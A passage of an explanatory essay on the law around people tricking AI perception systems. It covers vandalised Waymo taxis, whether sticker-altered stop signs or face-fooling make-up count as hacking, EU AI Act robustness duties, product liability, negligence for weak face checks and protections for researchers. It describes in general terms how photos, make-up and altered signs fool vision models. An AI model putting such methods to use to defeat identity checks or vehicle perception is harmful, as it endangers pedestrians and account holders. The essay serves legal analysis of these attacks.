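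The disagreement is about whether damage has to last. An English court decided in 1978 that spit on a police officer's raincoat was not damage, because a damp cloth would remove it. Another decided in 1986 that protesters had damaged a pavement with water-soluble paint, because the council had paid to wash it off. Egg on a taxi is closer to the paint, since Waymo paid for the cleaning, but neither decision binds a court in Colorado. Colorado also has an offence of obstructing a street, which requires no damage, but the press accounts do not make clear whether prosecutors considered it.

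San Francisco prosecutors had an easier case in August 2025, when the District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced four counts of vandalism against one man. Three counts alleged damage of more than $400, the level at which California prosecutors can charge a felony. The fourth alleged less damage by someone with earlier vandalism convictions.

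The man had allegedly damaged tyres, a mirror and a sensor, and caved in the windscreen of a taxi with a passenger inside. In the remaining incident, he allegedly dived on to a taxi's bonnet and put a cone on the car. The announcement does not match counts to incidents, but this incident is probably the smaller count because no breakage is mentioned. According to the announcement, which came before any trial, he was also on release in other felony cases at the time, one of which involved alleged damage to another Waymo.

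The two offices may read the law the same way, because a smashed windscreen is damage under any definition. At Waymo's figure of about $2,000 for 30 eggings, each Denver incident would also have fallen far below California's $400 line. Neither office treated misleading the car as an offence in itself. The San Francisco activists who put cones on empty taxis in 2023 apparently broke nothing, so any charge against them would probably have had to be for obstructing traffic.

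### Whether misleading a sensor is hacking

A hacking charge would make the deception itself the crime. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers such deception. Three of the five researchers had helped to show that stickers could make a model misread a stop sign. One part of the Act punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Courts have defined protected computers so broadly that a driverless car would almost certainly count.

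"Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" describes, as its main example, the founder of a driverless car company who defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and somebody is hurt. A prosecutor could argue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that the sign transmitted information to the car and endangered the public. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court accepted that a radio signal which jammed a police dispatch centre was a transmission. Courts have also applied the Act to people who swamped an organisation with emails or phone calls without breaking into anything.

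The defence could reply that the founder got past no security barrier, because the camera is designed to capture whatever is beside the road. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler discovered that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the Act because he had not bypassed any security. Calo and colleagues conclude that either side could win.

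They worry more about what would follow from a conviction. They imagine a shoplifter whose make-up makes face recognition mistake her for somebody else, while staff and other shoppers see her as she is. If altering a sign counts as transmitting information, so does altering a face. A passenger who wore such make-up to avoid government cameras at an airport might then count as a hacker too, because the Act does not always require harm when the computer belongs to the government. The Act also covers attempts, so a court might have to decide whether somebody who wore the make-up all day had tried to attack every camera they passed.

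The case against a hacking charge has become stronger since 2018. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The decision concerned a different part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a camera that looks at a public street is open to everyone who walks past. Prosecutors also have little need for a hacking charge when someone is hurt, since ordinary offences carry heavy penalties.

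The temptation to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is greater when nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, as in Denver. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of a system, and a traffic cone that stops a taxi impairs its availability. On that reading, a prank could become a federal crime if it cost the company at least $5,000 or threatened public safety. State laws may go further. In the Arkansas barcode case, the charges included computer fraud, although the scanner had read the label correctly.

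### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Calo and colleagues point out that the American Act doesn't make companies liable for making products with weaknesses. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does give makers of high-risk AI systems a duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

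This wording covers a paper mask as well as an optimised pattern, because it does not require anyone to have computed the input. A cone that stops a taxi fits less well, because the model identifies it correctly. Another paragraph may fit the cone better. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults that arise from their surroundings, particularly from interactions with people, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans.

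Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate. Makers must declare how accurate their systems are, but protection against attacks only has to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and want the technical standards still being drafted to draw on machine learning research. So a company whose face recognition system is fooled by one mask in 20 could not easily tell today whether the system would comply.

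Those standards are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected, and it postpones the duty. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, 16 months later than planned. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, a year later than planned.

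Systems sold before those dates have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. A shop could therefore use an older camera system for years without the duty applying to it.

The duty also leaves out many of the systems that people have managed to mislead. Article 15 seems to fit altered stop signs, but it will not bind car makers directly because cars belong to a group of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, which will probably include many industrial robots, into the same group. A phone's face unlock falls outside the Act's category of remote biometric identification, which excludes checks that only confirm a person's claimed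 identity.

### Paying for a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is more useful to injured people. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, while cars put on the market earlier stay under national laws based on a 1985 directive. Both sets of rules make manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. Under the new directive, software counts as a product and defects are easier to prove.

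A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a victim by blaming someone else who contributed to the harm. The 1985 directive had the same rule, but the new directive's introductory notes, which appear in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, apply it to "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability". The rule covers any act by a third party, so it applies to altering a sign even though that is not a typical cyberattack.

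The rule helps only if the product was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. An injured person could argue that researchers have warned of altered signs since 2017, that manufacturers can foresee them, and that a careful human would have read the sign correctly. The manufacturer could answer that it sold a driver's aid, told drivers to keep watching the road, and cannot be expected to foresee every sticker. Its answer would be stronger if the sign had misled people too.

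A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so McAfee's finding that a newer camera avoided the error would not be enough to show that the earlier version was defective. Although the directive does not itself require software updates, a manufacturer that could have sent out an update needed for safety, and did not, cannot escape liability by arguing that the car was safe when sold.

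Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. Every published attack therefore weakens this defence for later products, even if the company's engineers never read the paper.

Most pedestrians would find it almost impossible to prove a defect in an AI model, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect is likely, and the company can then try to disprove it. In a case involving the car that missed stop signs in the four-car test, a court could order the manufacturer to hand over what the researchers reported to it.

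The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or lost private data. Waymo could not claim cleaning costs under it, and a shop could not claim for stock lost to a switched barcode. It would probably not cover money that a thief stole by using a photo to pass a face check, because nothing was destroyed.

American product liability is mostly state law. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A crime by a third person can break the legal link between the defect and the injury, but generally not if the crime was the danger the manufacturer should have guarded against. Both sides would therefore argue mainly about whether the manufacturer should have foreseen altered signs, much as in Europe.

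The closest large verdict came in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver had been using Autopilot and had taken his eyes off the road; the case did not involve manipulation. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The case shows that a manufacturer may have to pay even when someone else made the more obvious mistake.

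Calo and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already pursues companies for poor data security, could also treat a failure to protect products against known tricks as an unfair practice. They acknowledge some tension between wanting a narrow law for people who mislead machines and a broad duty for the companies that make them. They answer that the commission could require resilience without classing every trick as hacking. That seems right, because whether a company protected its product well enough is a separate question from whether the person who tricked it committed a crime.

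Britain has kept product liability rules based on the 1985 directive and added a separate system for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for what the vehicle does while driving itself. Companies commit an offence if they hide safety information from the regulator, which could include knowledge that certain altered signs mislead their cars. The government's 2025 timetable scheduled the full scheme for the second half of 2027.

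The British standard concerns overall safety, so a vehicle could meet it while misreading a sign that every human would read correctly. A regulator would have to decide whether the weakness was serious enough to withdraw approval.

### When relying on a weak check is negligent

Operators are the shops, employers, banks and taxi companies that rely on camera systems, which someone else may have made. If a shop sells a grill for the price of soup, it bears the loss itself and has nobody to compensate. Negligence matters when someone else bears the loss, such as a customer whose belongings an impostor collects.

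American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose a storage company lets customers in by face recognition. A break-in would cost a customer $200,000, and a good liveness check would cost the company $5,000 a year. If the yearly chance of a break-in with a photo is 1 per cent, P × L is $2,000 and the company may reasonably do without the check. If a published test then shows that photos fool the model it uses and the chance rises to 5 per cent, P × L is $10,000 and the company is negligent. The figures are invented, but they show how a test result can change a company's legal position even if its equipment stays the same.

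A company is not necessarily excused because everybody in its trade uses the same equipment. Hand rejected that defence in 1932, in a case about tugs without radios that lost their barges in a storm the weather forecasts had predicted. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand held that a whole trade may lag behind what care requires. By that reasoning, the fact that most phones in the Which? tests opened for a photo would not excuse a bank that relied on them. Most British banking apps already refuse the weaker kind of face check, so a bank that accepted it would also fall below the trade's own standard.

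Specific laws often decide who is liable without any argument about negligence. In Britain and the EU, a bank must generally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly careless. The bank therefore normally bears the loss when a photo passes its face check, which gives it a strong reason to buy a better one. Websites that must keep children out can be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A site with no challenge age and no liveness detection would struggle to argue that its age check was highly effective.

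Liability is harder to judge for driverless taxis. A court would be reluctant to call a taxi company negligent because its car stayed still while a person stood in front of it. A claim that the company took too long to send help is more promising, because after several published cases of trapped passengers, the company could hardly say that it had not expected another.

### What protects researchers

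Researchers who test these systems do the same things as attackers, and the law does not always distinguish between them. Calo and colleagues point out that the American anti-hacking Act has no exception for research. US copyright law, by contrast, exempts some good-faith work on encryption. Private companies can also sue under the anti-hacking Act. They have to show harm, but the threat of a lawsuit alone may stop a university team from testing a product whose maker wants to avoid embarrassment. Calo and colleagues recommend an explicit exemption for research into how well AI systems withstand attack.

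In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test for a flaw to get it fixed and who take care not to harm the public. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. Britain passed its Computer Misuse Act 1990 without a defence for researchers.

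Researchers who test physical manipulations protect themselves mainly by using their own property or getting permission. Wang and colleagues did not alter a public sign or break into anyone's computer in their four-car test, so prosecutors would have little to charge them with even under a broad reading of the hacking laws. Altering a real stop sign at a junction for the same experiment would have been a crime whatever the purpose, and no research exemption should change that.

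Testing other people's equipment is riskier. It is unclear, for example, whether the operators had agreed to Kneron's 2019 tests of payment terminals and an airport gate. A deceptive payment attempt can look like fraud, although a tester who pays their own bill and tells the operator afterwards would normally lack the dishonest intent that fraud requires. Getting written permission first is much safer, but it lets the operator prepare, so the result may be a poor guide to how the equipment performs on an ordinary day.

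### One altered sign and an injured pedestrian

Suppose somebody alters a 30 mph sign so that a car reads it as 40 mph. The driver is using cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit signs it reads, so the car speeds up and hits a pedestrian who steps into the road. Nobody finds out who altered the sign.

The pedestrian would first have to show that the extra speed mattered. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car at 30 mph stops within about 33 metres and one at 40 mph within about 50. If the pedestrian stepped out 35 metres ahead, the slower car would have stopped just in time, while the faster one would have hit them at about 32 mph. At 60 metres, either car could have stopped, and the cause would be a driver who was not looking. At 10 metres, neither driver would have begun to brake, so the sign would have made the impact harder but would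 not have caused the collision.

In an ordinary car, the driver remains responsible for its speed and would usually be the first person to face a claim. The driver's insurer would pay if the driver had been careless, for example by letting the car accelerate in an obvious 30 mph area. In some countries, including Germany, the car's keeper is liable even if no one was careless. A claim against the manufacturer matters if the driver was not at fault or the insurance doesn't cover the whole loss.

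| Place and type of car | What the pedestrian would have to show | Effect of the missing vandal |
|---|---|---|
| EU, car marketed from 9 December 2026 | Against the manufacturer, a defect that caused the injury, with help from the presumptions | None on what the manufacturer owes |
| United States, ordinary car | Driver's negligence, or a defective design under state law | May reduce the manufacturer's share or end its liability |
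| Britain, ordinary car | Driver's negligence, or a defect under the 1987 Consumer Protection Act | None on what the manufacturer owes, if the car is defective |
| Britain, authorised self-driving car | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | None, since the insurer pays first |

The last row comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. This is the simplest arrangement for an injured pedestrian, who does not have to explain how a camera reads a sign.

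The difference between the first two rows can be very large. Suppose the injuries are worth one million euros or dollars, and a court finds the vandal 70 per cent responsible and the manufacturer 30 per cent. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer must pay the whole million and can try to recover the vandal's part if the vandal is found. In an American state where each party pays only its own share, the pedestrian gets $300,000 from the manufacturer and, if the vandal is never found, nothing more. In a state that makes each party liable for the full amount, the manufacturer must pay the whole million, as in Europe.

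All of this assumes that somebody notices the altered sign. If a road crew replaces it before investigators look, the car will seem to have sped up for no reason, and the driver will probably take the blame. A log of the speed limits the camera read would reveal the error. The notes to the EU directive say that courts should presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires, so lawmakers could make such cases much easier to resolve by requiring cars to record the signs they act on.
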